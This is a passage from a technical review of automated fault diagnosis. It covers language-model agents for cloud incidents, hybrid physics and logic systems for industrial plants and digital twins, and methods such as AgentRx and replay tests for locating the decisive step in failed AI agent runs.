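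Stronger models also give more consistent answers, which was one of EoG's main claimed advantages. The database agent and Codex had no fixed program guiding them. With GPT-6 Luna, each solved about a third of the 90 cases in some runs but not others. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, that share fell to 7 or 8 percent, and Codex's average accuracy rose from 68.9 to 87.0 percent.

Some of the structure may be redundant even without a language model. In *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, Buljić (2026) trained ranking programs that differed only in whether they used the dependency graph. On failures resembling the training data, the graph improved the score by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance. The other telemetry may already contain most of what the graph adds in these benchmarks. The graph is still useful for checking diagnoses,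 because a solver needs the dependencies between services as input.

A check may become less useful as the agent improves. Suppose a check rejects half of an agent's wrong diagnoses and, because of errors in the system model, 10 percent of its correct ones. If the agent gets 50 of 100 diagnoses right, the check rejects 25 wrong ones and 5 correct ones, so most rejections are justified. If a better agent gets 90 right, the same check rejects 5 wrong ones and 9 correct ones. Engineers would then have good reason to ignore it, unless the system model had also improved.

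## Hybrid systems for equipment, plants and digital twins

None of the cloud systems gave a solver rules for how each component should behave. Such rules often exist for industrial equipment, because engineers designed it using physical laws. In a heat exchanger, for example, a hot stream warms a cold one. If no heat escapes and both streams are the same liquid at the same flow rate, the hot stream should cool by about as many degrees as the cold one warms.

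Suppose the hot stream cools from 300 to 200 °C while the cold one warms from 150 to 250 °C. If the thermometer at the hot stream's outlet then reads 210 °C, the hot stream seems to cool by only 90 degrees while the cold one warms by 100. At least one sensor must be wrong, or heat is flowing where it shouldn't. No comparable law relates the errors in a shop's orders service to the state of its database.

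Equipment also changes less often than software. Pipes can stay in place for years, while a web service may change every week. Designers choose where to put the sensors on equipment, but a web service's telemetry depends on what its programmers thought to record.

### Noise, thresholds and wear

With noisy sensors, the alarm threshold is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. Suppose the difference in the heat exchanger normally varies with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the alarm goes off at 6 °C. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the sensors report once a second, that gives about ten false alarms an hour. Averaging 100 independent readings cuts the standard deviation to 0.2 °C, so the threshold could safely be much lower, but the alarm would take over a minute and a half to respond.

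Wear is harder to handle. As deposits build up inside a heat exchanger, it transfers less heat, but the heat lost by one stream still equals the heat gained by the other, so the heat balance stays normal. Detecting the deposits requires a second equation that predicts how much heat the exchanger should transfer. Engineers usually fit that equation to plant data. If they refit it every month to keep the residual near zero, they will gradually come to count the deposits as part of a healthy exchanger.

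Some quantities have no sensor. In the purification loop of a liquid-sodium test facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, nothing measures the sodium's temperature directly, so thermometers sit on the outside of the pipes, under insulation. A program can calculate missing values from physical laws and the other readings. These calculated values, called virtual sensors, are only as reliable as the real sensors they are calculated from.

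### A physics program finds the fault and GPT-4 explains it

Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, used that sodium loop to test a system that strictly separates diagnosis from explanation. PRO-AID, a consistency-based diagnosis program, compares the plant's readings with equations for healthy components. GPT-4 receives PRO-AID's results, a list of sensors and possible faults, and a record of which sensors each residual uses, then answers the operator's questions.

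Operators at the facility added 10 °C to the reading of thermometer TC 117, at the hot outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals became large enough to count as symptoms. PRO-AID matched this pattern to a fault in TC 117, and GPT-4 reported the fault and the sensors involved.

All five residuals use both TC 117 and a flow meter, FT 103. To tell which one is faulty, PRO-AID also needs the residuals that stayed near zero, since each of its nine listed faults should disturb a different set of residuals. This assumes that a fault disturbs every residual in its set. A smaller error in TC 117 might have pushed only three residuals past their thresholds, and that pattern could match a different fault or none.

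GPT-4's explanations were less precise than the diagnosis. When asked why the other faults had been ruled out, it answered that they would have triggered a different set of residuals, but it didn't give the set for any of them. It also correctly concluded that a thermometer was working normally, but described the thermometer's readings as "becoming less consistent over time", which hardly supports that conclusion.

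With this arrangement, a mistake by GPT-4 can mislead an operator but can't change PRO-AID's diagnosis. A program could check the fault and residuals GPT-4 names against PRO-AID's output. However, Dave and colleagues demonstrated the system on only one fault, with no baseline, so their experiment can't show whether operators do better with GPT-4 than with a plain printout of the same results.

### A logic model that asks a language model for help

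In a chip factory, much of the evidence is in maintenance notes and past incident reports, which can't be entered into equations. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (Hu, Marandi and Modarres, 2026) uses a dynamic master logic model to decide when to consult a language model about these documents. Experts define the links in this dynamic master logic model, although Marandi and Modarres have also worked on generating such models from reactor documents.

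The model uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one example, an engine needs a temperature of at least 80.0 °C and the sensor reads 79.9. Under ordinary logic, this is a failure. Under fuzzy logic, "the temperature is OK" is true to degree 0.99, so the engine still counts as almost fully healthy. The 0.99 measures how well the reading fits the word "OK" and is not a probability.

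In a worked case, two electrical measurements drifted in opposite directions over several wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) but stayed within their normal limits. The logic model classified the joint drift as a risk but couldn't determine which of several causes was responsible, so it sent the pattern and some relevant maintenance records to a language model. According to the language model's output, similar drifts had often followed the gradual failure of a temperature control for the gas supply.

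A fixed formula converts such an answer and its confidence into a limited change in the logic model's beliefs. The program reduces or ignores the change if the answer is unstable or conflicts with the logic model's causal links. These limits reduce the benefit of good answers as well as the harm from bad ones. The prompt instructs the language model not to add causal links, so it can't supply a cause that the experts left out.

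The researchers tested the system on 117 production lots from six months at one factory. Each lot had about 1,300 process steps and over 3,200 monitoring channels. They took the true causes from engineers' investigation reports. They compared the system with the usual method of fixed alarm limits and manual investigation, and with a language model that could search the records but had no logic model.

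| | Alarm limits and engineers | Language model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a fault | 7.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Time to find the root cause | 15.2 hours | 8.9 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Recall | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Decision steps that can be traced | 18% | 42% | 96% |

The language model alone accounts for two thirds of the rise in F1 from 0.59 to 0.83 that the abstract highlights. The logic model improved accuracy mainly by reducing false alarms. These figures imply that, for every 100 real faults, the language model alone would find 78 and raise about 30 false alarms, while the hybrid would find 81 and raise about 14. Fewer false alarms could matter a lot to engineers who have to investigate each one.

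The traceability figure measures whether the system recorded its steps, not whether they were right. Hu, Marandi and Modarres credit fuzzy logic and the handling of time for the hybrid's lead, but they didn't remove either one to measure its effect. The data are confidential, and Hu is the chief executive of DML Inc., a company named after the method, so an independent test would be useful.

### Testing a proposal in a simulator

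In another type of hybrid, the language model makes a proposal and a simulator tests it. The simulator is often part of a digital twin, a digital representation that engineers keep up to date with a particular installation. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), one agent chooses a new operating state for a faulty plant and another works out the settings for its equipment. A digital twin tests those settings before anyone applies them. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same general approach, in which the language model plans within set limits and a separate step rejects inadmissible plans.

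These simulations test the response to a fault, not the diagnosis. Suppose the level in a tank is falling and an agent diagnoses an outlet valve that is stuck open. It plans to pump in more liquid, and the plan passes because it restores the level in a simulation with the valve stuck open. If the real tank has a leak instead, the same plan may restore the level while spilling more liquid on the floor.

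*OperAItor* (2026), a system for chemical plants, uses a language model to rank faults from a catalogue, list the evidence for and against each, and suggest checks an operator could make. The paper acknowledges that the result "remains an inference, not a verified statement". A wrong diagnosis can affect which responses the planner considers.

To test the diagnosis itself, an engineer would put the proposed fault into the simulator, run it under the plant's recent conditions and compare the simulated readings with the real ones. This requires a fault model, and as *From Detection to Action* acknowledges, a twin can't simulate a fault that nobody has described. The twin's results may also be misleading if its equations don't match the plant, or if the plant's sensors are noisy or its equipment has worn.

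Some twins predict only healthy behaviour. *AgenticTwin* (2026) combines a twin that detects anomalies with language-model agents that interpret them. Its benchmark adds artificial anomalies to real weather-sensor data. A twin trained only on healthy readings can detect an unexpected temperature, but it can't test an agent's claim that a vent is blocked, because it can't predict how a blocked vent would affect the temperature.

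A simulator can also replace the broken machine in tests. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) measures how efficiently agents diagnose a simulated appliance. The simulator supplies the test cases and the correct diagnoses, but it doesn't check the agent's reasoning.

### When a factory and its simulation disagree

A factory simulation gradually becomes less accurate as the real factory changes. In *LLM-Assisted Diagnostics for Simulation–Reality Discrepancies in Manufacturing Systems*, Bhat, Akcay and Martagan (2026) use a language model to work out what has changed. They tested the method on the Intel Mini Fab, a standard, simplified chip-factory model with five machines.

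The first step is a statistical check that the difference is more than noise. It compares the average of a measure, such as output per hour, between the factory and the simulation:

D = (factory average − simulation average) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and n is the number of runs of each. In one case, output fell from 0.394 to 0.347 lots per hour over 30 runs, which gives a D of about −5.4. A D beyond about ±1.96 counts as a real change.

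Claude Sonnet 4 then gets a description of the factory, the changes in output and production time, and detailed logs from both the "factory" and the simulation. It scores eight possible causes, such as slower machines, longer repairs or smaller storage areas. In the same case, repairs took 636 minutes in the "factory" and 422 in the simulation, machines failed more often, and each transport move took more than twice as long. Claude correctly ranked these three causes first.

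Across 42 scenarios with one to three causes each, Claude's top three suggestions included 75 percent of the true causes on average. Choosing at random would give 38 percent. In 26 scenarios, the top three included all the true causes.

Claude always found changes in machine reliability and transport, which have their own entries in the logs, but it found slower processing only 58 percent of the time. A slow machine makes production lots pile up in front of it, and Claude often blamed storage or transport instead, much as cloud agents blame the service that shows the symptom.

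Random choice is a weak baseline here, because a simple program that ranked the causes by how much their log entries had changed would also have found the longer repairs. Bhat and colleagues didn't test such a program. The "factory" was a second copy of the simulation with altered settings, so it had no faulty sensors, missing records or causes outside the list.

The statistical test checks that something has changed, but nothing checks Claude's explanation. The obvious next step would be to put the suggested change into the simulation and see whether the difference disappears, which would be easy because the simulator is already running.

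### What a match with the simulator proves

Suppose a machine processes 10 lots a day when running and runs 90 percent of the time, so it averages 9 lots a day. One week the average drops to 7.2. An agent suggests that the machine has slowed to 8 lots a day, and the simulator gives the same output for that speed, 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. But the output would also be 7.2 if the machine still worked at full speed and breakdowns had cut its running time to 72 percent, since 10 × 0.72 = 7.2.

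If the simulator is accurate, the match proves that a slower machine would be enough to explain the output. This is the abductive test described earlier, with a simulator instead of logical rules. The match doesn't rule out the breakdowns, and if both faults predict the readings equally well, it doesn't change their relative probabilities. The repair log would distinguish the two faults, because only breakdowns would increase the time under repair.

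A match is even weaker evidence if the agent can adjust the size of the fault. Almost any fault that reduces output can produce exactly 7.2 lots a day at the right severity. An engineer should therefore use some readings to set the severity and keep others, such as queue lengths, for the test. In the sodium loop, a thermometer reading 10 °C too high looked by itself just like hotter sodium, but the other sensors around the heat exchanger fitted only a thermometer error.

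A mismatch doesn't prove a diagnosis wrong either, because the simulator may be out of date or the fault may be real but of a different size. Even a diagnosis that has passed should stay open to revision. In the simulated factories from the earlier section, Lee and colleagues let a later contradictory reading refute a hypothesis their program had already confirmed.

### Ninety runs on a small digital twin

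Some digital twins store records without simulating anything. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (Tacheny, 2026) uses only a twin's records, a graph of services and equipment with notes attached. Tacheny argues that a twin can't give every fact its own field, because people have to understand each new field and keep it current. A technician will instead write a note such as "switch replaced last week".

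Two incidents can have identical graphs and structured fields while their notes point to different causes. A program that reads only the structured fields must give both incidents the same answer, so it will be wrong about at least one. The same is true of a solver if nobody translates the notes into logic.

Tacheny tested whether agents could read the notes. His nine invented incidents all use the same graph, with six pieces of equipment supporting two services. An agent starts with a complaint such as "TransactionService is degraded since Tuesday". It has tools to find the relevant equipment and read its notes and events, and is instructed to read them all. It then names the faulty equipment, one of five cause types (including "unknown") and the notes that support its answer.

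Each model tried each incident ten times, for 90 runs. A program compared the answers with the key and counted one as fully correct only if the equipment, cause type and exact set of notes all matched.

| Model | Correct equipment | Fully correct | Fully correct when clues were spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96.7% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88% | 86.7% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 68.2% | 10% |
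| GPT-OSS-120B | 63% | 55.6% | 27% |

Claude Opus 4.7 named the right equipment and cause type in all 90 runs. It lost points in three runs of an incident where a rack had a faulty power unit, because it also cited notes showing that other machines were in different, healthy racks. Those notes help rule out the other machines, so an engineer might well prefer an answer that includes them.

The equipment score needs some care because the same database was at fault in every incident. An agent that always blamed the database would have named the exact equipment in eight of the nine incidents, or 89 percent, a higher score than any model except Opus. It would still have had to guess the cause type and the notes. Tacheny acknowledges this shortcut and says the benchmark measures whether agents read the notes correctly, not how much reading them improves on such a guess.

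Ninety runs are also much less evidence than 90 incidents. Running each of nine incidents ten times shows how consistent a model is, but it doesn't test the model on more incidents. Even if the nine were a random sample of real incidents, nine successes out of nine would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With 90 successes on 90 separate incidents, the limit would be about 3 percent.

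The results are good evidence that a strong model can combine a few short, accurate notes. They provide little evidence about how an agent would perform in an installation with thousands of machines, where it can't read everything and has to choose where to look. Tacheny didn't test that choice, and he suggests that a single model call containing all the notes might have done as well.

Apart from the answer key, the only automatic checks on the agent's work were whether it used its tools properly and whether the items it mentioned had appeared in the tools' results. Opus passed both checks every time. But they can't detect a wrong or outdated note, and Tacheny left stale and contradictory notes out of the benchmark. In the incident with the faulty power unit, the note describes a replacement as "scheduled but not yet completed". In a real data centre, that note could easily remain a month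 after someone replaced the unit.

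## Diagnosing the failures of AI agents

AI agents themselves also fail. A shop's customer-service agent may refund the wrong order, or a coding agent may write a patch that doesn't pass its tests. Usually nothing crashes, and the main evidence is a step-by-step record of the run, containing the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Some records have more than a hundred steps. The task is to find the step from which the run never recovered.

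Early automated methods performed poorly. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, identified the agent responsible for the failure 53.5 percent of the time but the step responsible only 14.2 percent. One difficulty is that the most visible mistake often comes late in the run. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action usually isn't the one that decided on it. For example, an agent that pays a wrong refund at step 30 may have misread the refund policy at step 8.

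### The decisive step

Under Who&When's counterfactual definition, a step is decisive if replacing it with a correct one, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would make the run succeed. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover.

These definitions can lead to different steps. In one Who&When run, a web-browsing agent couldn't open the documents it needed at step 3. The coordinating agent switched to a file-reading agent, and work continued until step 33, when the file-reading agent tried to open a file that didn't exist. The Who&When label is step 3. Barke and colleagues chose step 33 because the system had recovered from the first problem. But step 3 may well be right under the counterfactual definition, since the system wouldn't have needed the file-reading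 agent if the web-browsing agent had opened the documents.

The labels are often doubtful. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and found the label uncertain in 14. Nine of the 14 runs contained several attempts at the task, each of which could have its own decisive mistake. In seven of the 14, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones, so uncertain labels probably account for some of its low accuracy.

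### Rules in place of a wiring diagram

The system model for an agent's run can come from three sources:

- Tool schemas specify what inputs each tool accepts and what it returns.
- Written policies set rules such as "get the customer's confirmation before cancelling an order".
- Earlier tool outputs establish facts. If a tool has reported that an order was shipped, the agent shouldn't later tell the customer that it is still in the warehouse.

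Like the model of the multiplier circuit, these sources describe correct behaviour and don't include a fault model. The record usually contains every tool result the agent received, which makes it more complete than most telemetry, but it may not show what the customer wanted. Many agents also have no written policy. Barke and colleagues had one for their retail agent but not for the agents that handled cloud incidents or web tasks.

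### How AgentRx works

AgentRx turns these sources into constraints and tests the run against them:

1. It converts the record into a common format.
2. A language model writes general constraints from the tool schemas and, if there is one, the policy.
3. At each step, the model writes further constraints from the task and the record so far.
4. Each constraint has a condition and an assertion. The condition determines whether the constraint applies at a given step, for example because the agent is calling a particular tool. If it applies, AgentRx tests the assertion, and otherwise it skips the constraint.
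5. AgentRx logs every violation with its step number and the evidence.
6. A language-model judge reads the run, the violations and a checklist of questions about nine kinds of failure. It then picks the decisive step and the kind of failure.

In one run, a retail agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. The constraint applies because the agent's message is about T-shirts, and it requires the number in the message to equal the number of options marked as available in the latest tool response. A short Python program extracts the first number from the message, counts the available options and finds that the two don't match. The log contains the agent's claim and the tool response that contradicts it.

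This program gives the same result every time, and anyone can read it, but a language model wrote it and it can be wrong. If it finds no number directly before the word "available", it takes the first number in the message. For example, it would extract 3 from "T-shirts come in 3 colours, and 11 options are available" and might report a violation that never happened.

Other constraints need a language model to test them. One requires the agent to describe an order change, and the customer to agree to it, before the agent makes the change. A model reads the surrounding messages and marks each part of the constraint as a clear pass, a clear fail or unclear. AgentRx ignores the unclear parts and passes the constraint unless a part clearly fails. This should reduce false alarms, but it also means that missing evidence counts as a pass. The better solver program in the shop example would report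 "undetermined" instead.

### Results on 170 failed runs

Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs by hand, which took 62.5 hours. Three people independently labelled 30 of them and reached an average agreement of 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers take this as evidence that their nine kinds of failure are well defined. They don't give a separate figure for agreement on the failure step.

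In relative terms, AgentRx located the step 75 percent more accurately on average than earlier work. Compared with an adapted version of the Who&When method, it raised accuracy from 18.8 to 42.7 percent on retail runs (still less than half), from 64.3 to 82.5 percent on cloud incidents, and from 32.6 to 61.5 percent on a mixed set from earlier benchmarks.

The ablations show how much the constraints contribute. This table gives the percentage of runs in which the judge, GPT-5, picked exactly the right step:

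| Runs | Number of runs | Median steps | Judge alone | With violations | With checklist | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 39 | 36 | 29.9 | 42.7 | 30.8 | 39.3 |
| Cloud incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 80.2 |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 35.6 |
| Mixed | 45 | 10 | 51.9 | 61.5 | 55.6 | 61.5 |

The judge alone beat the adapted Who&When method on all three sets, so a good part of the 75 percent does not come from the constraints. Across all 170 runs, adding the violations raises accuracy from about 49 to 55 percent. The gain is largest on the retail runs, which had a written policy, but even there it is only about five more correct answers out of 39. On cloud incidents, the checklist without violations scored best, and those runs were so short that a random guess would often be right.

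The effect of adding the violations also depends on how the model writes the constraints and which model is used. When the model wrote all the constraints at once from the full record, adding the violations lowered accuracy on the mixed set from 51.9 to 47.4 percent. With OpenAI's o3 instead of GPT-5, adding the violations alone slightly reduced accuracy on the retail runs, but adding both the violations and the checklist raised it from 29.1 to 34.2 percent.

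### How much of the verdict is checkable

A program can check that the agent's reported count of 11 shirts differs from the count in the tool response, and a person can review whether the constraint is fair. But only the judge decides whether the miscount made the run fail and whether the agent could still have recovered.

The judge may also override the violations if the rest of the run suggests that they are wrong or irrelevant. This is sensible because some violations are false alarms, but it means that an engineer can review the final verdict but can't check it with a program, even when a program has confirmed every violation in the log. Barke and colleagues don't report how many violations were detected by code, or how often the judge overrode one. It would help if the judge had to name the violation behind each verdict, so that an engineer could at least tell which verdicts rest on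 code and which rest on a language model's reading.

In classical diagnosis, a program can calculate the minimal diagnoses from the conflicts, but there is no comparable theorem for deriving the decisive step from a list of violations. The list may also be incomplete, because AgentRx tests only what a language model has written constraints for, whereas SymDiag's encodings let a solver test each step of an argument.

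### Why a violated rule need not be the cause

Most mistakes in a failed run aren't decisive. The annotators marked 295 failures in the 44 runs on web and file tasks, nearly seven per run, but each run has only one decisive step.

Some violations are harmless. In what appears to be the T-shirt run, the agent had also broken an earlier policy rule by describing the products before verifying the customer's identity, but skipping that check doesn't change the number of shirts. Barke and colleagues use the run as an example of an agent misreading a tool's output.

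Other diagnosed errors are symptoms of earlier ones. In one web task, the coordinating agent planned the rest of its work on the false assumption that a PDF had downloaded. Much later, at step 51, a content filter blocked a request. AgentRx focused on the block, which was real, and missed the earlier false assumption.

*VERSE* (2026) measures how often deliberately injected faults make an agent's run fail. Only 35.7 percent of the faults did. Duplicating a retry loop caused failure 99.2 percent of the time, while cutting off part of the agent's context caused it 0.4 percent of the time. Two faults together caused failure in 81 percent of runs, more than either fault alone, so a diagnosis that looks for a single decisive step can miss a combination of faults.

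A run can also fail without the agent breaking any rule that AgentRx can detect. In a third of the retail runs, the decisive problem was that the customer left out necessary information, such as which of several black lamps to order. AgentRx didn't correctly identify this failure in any of those runs, with or without the violations.

### Locating the step without constraints

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) diagnoses the failures of coding agents without using any constraints. A language model first reads the failed test and guesses which phase of the work went wrong. The software then hides most tool outputs, keeping those that contain code changes or words such as "error". An investigating agent reads what is left and opens hidden outputs when it needs them.

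On 102 failed runs averaging 52 steps, TrajAudit found the exact step 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.4 percent for the best earlier methods. Removing the initial guess lowered its accuracy to 34.3 percent, and removing the hiding lowered it to 38.2 percent. In 81 percent of its errors, it picked a step that was too late. A flawed plan may leave no visible trace until the agent writes code based on it, many steps later. AgentRx's constraints could have the same problem, because a plan can be wrong without contradicting a policy or a tool output.

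*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that picks out the decisive step in a failed run without using a language model. The program represents each step by its words and short strings of characters. It learns from labelled failures which features distinguish the decisive step from the others in the same run, then scores each step in a new run and picks the one with the highest score. A diagnosis takes about 9 milliseconds.

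RecordRoute found the exact step where the error occurred in 90.9 percent of 6,257 runs from Who&When Pro, but in only 27.1 percent of 218 natural failures from another benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro takes successful runs, injects one error into each and keeps those that then fail. This gives reliable labels, but the injected errors may look different from the text around them. When Duan and colleagues masked the numbers and most meaningful words and withheld the task, accuracy fell only to 86.8 percent. RecordRoute may therefore be recognising the style of an injected step more than its content. On agent designs missing from its training data, it was right about 49 percent of the time overall, about the same as always guessing the last step.

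Nobody has compared AgentRx, TrajAudit and RecordRoute on the same runs, so their scores don't show whether constraints make a diagnosis more accurate. Constraints do give a reviewer more information. TrajAudit provides a justification, which matched the annotators' explanation 52.9 percent of the time, while RecordRoute provides only a location and an error type.

### Replaying a corrected step

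None of these three methods reruns the agent to test its answer. A replay restores the state just before the suspected step, replaces the agent's action with a better one and lets the same agent continue. If the run now succeeds, that is direct evidence that correcting the step would have prevented the failure.

To check 30 of their labels, Wang and colleagues had an annotator write a correction for each labelled step, and all 30 runs succeeded when replayed with the corrections. This supports the labels, but it doesn't show that each one marks the earliest decisive step. If a correction at step 20 works, an earlier one might have worked too, and ruling that out would require trying every possible correction to steps 1 to 19.

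A replay can also succeed by luck, because agents behave differently from run to run. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several replacements for a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. If an agent would succeed on 20 percent of reruns anyway, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of five reruns with useless replacements would succeed.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore subtract a control. They continue the run five times with the corrected action and five times with the agent's original action:

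Causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

One benchmark has 62 failures from a simulated back office. Replaying the original action at a random step led to success 27.7 percent of the time. Thirteen language models each suggested one correction per run. The best, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on causal repair, although the differences between the models could be due to chance.

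In one run, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries sent a faulty email at step 43. All five continuations succeeded with a corrected email, compared with one out of five with the original. Correcting step 34, by making the agent read an order it had skipped, also raised the number of successes from zero to three. Both diagnoses pass the test, and most models chose step 43.

The control also tests whether a failure was unrecoverable, as Barke and colleagues' definition requires. One model blamed a refund at step 42 of the same run. The agent still succeeded in three of five continuations that kept the original refund, so the run was still recoverable after that step. It never succeeded with the model's proposed correction.

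A failed replay counts against a diagnosis only if the agent carried out the correction. Ma and colleagues tested 99 corrections on one set of web tasks. They validated 16 of the diagnoses, partly validated 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agent didn't follow the new instruction. In one case, the agent had to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool to do so.

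The restored state also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. Even with the same random seed, 9 of the restored runs diverged from the original when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and 20 did at a failure rate of 20 percent, because the saved states left out the position in the random number sequence. Restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, so comparing copies would have missed the problem. The final result never changed, but the test used a fixed procedure instead of a language model, so the effect on a real agent is unknown.

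A violated constraint can suggest which correction to test by replaying the run. In the T-shirt run, an engineer could replace 11 with the count from the tool response and let the agent continue. If the agent then completes the task in eight of ten continuations, compared with one of ten after the original message, that is good evidence that the miscount mattered. If it succeeds once in ten either way, the agent still miscounted the shirts, but something else is probably making the run fail.
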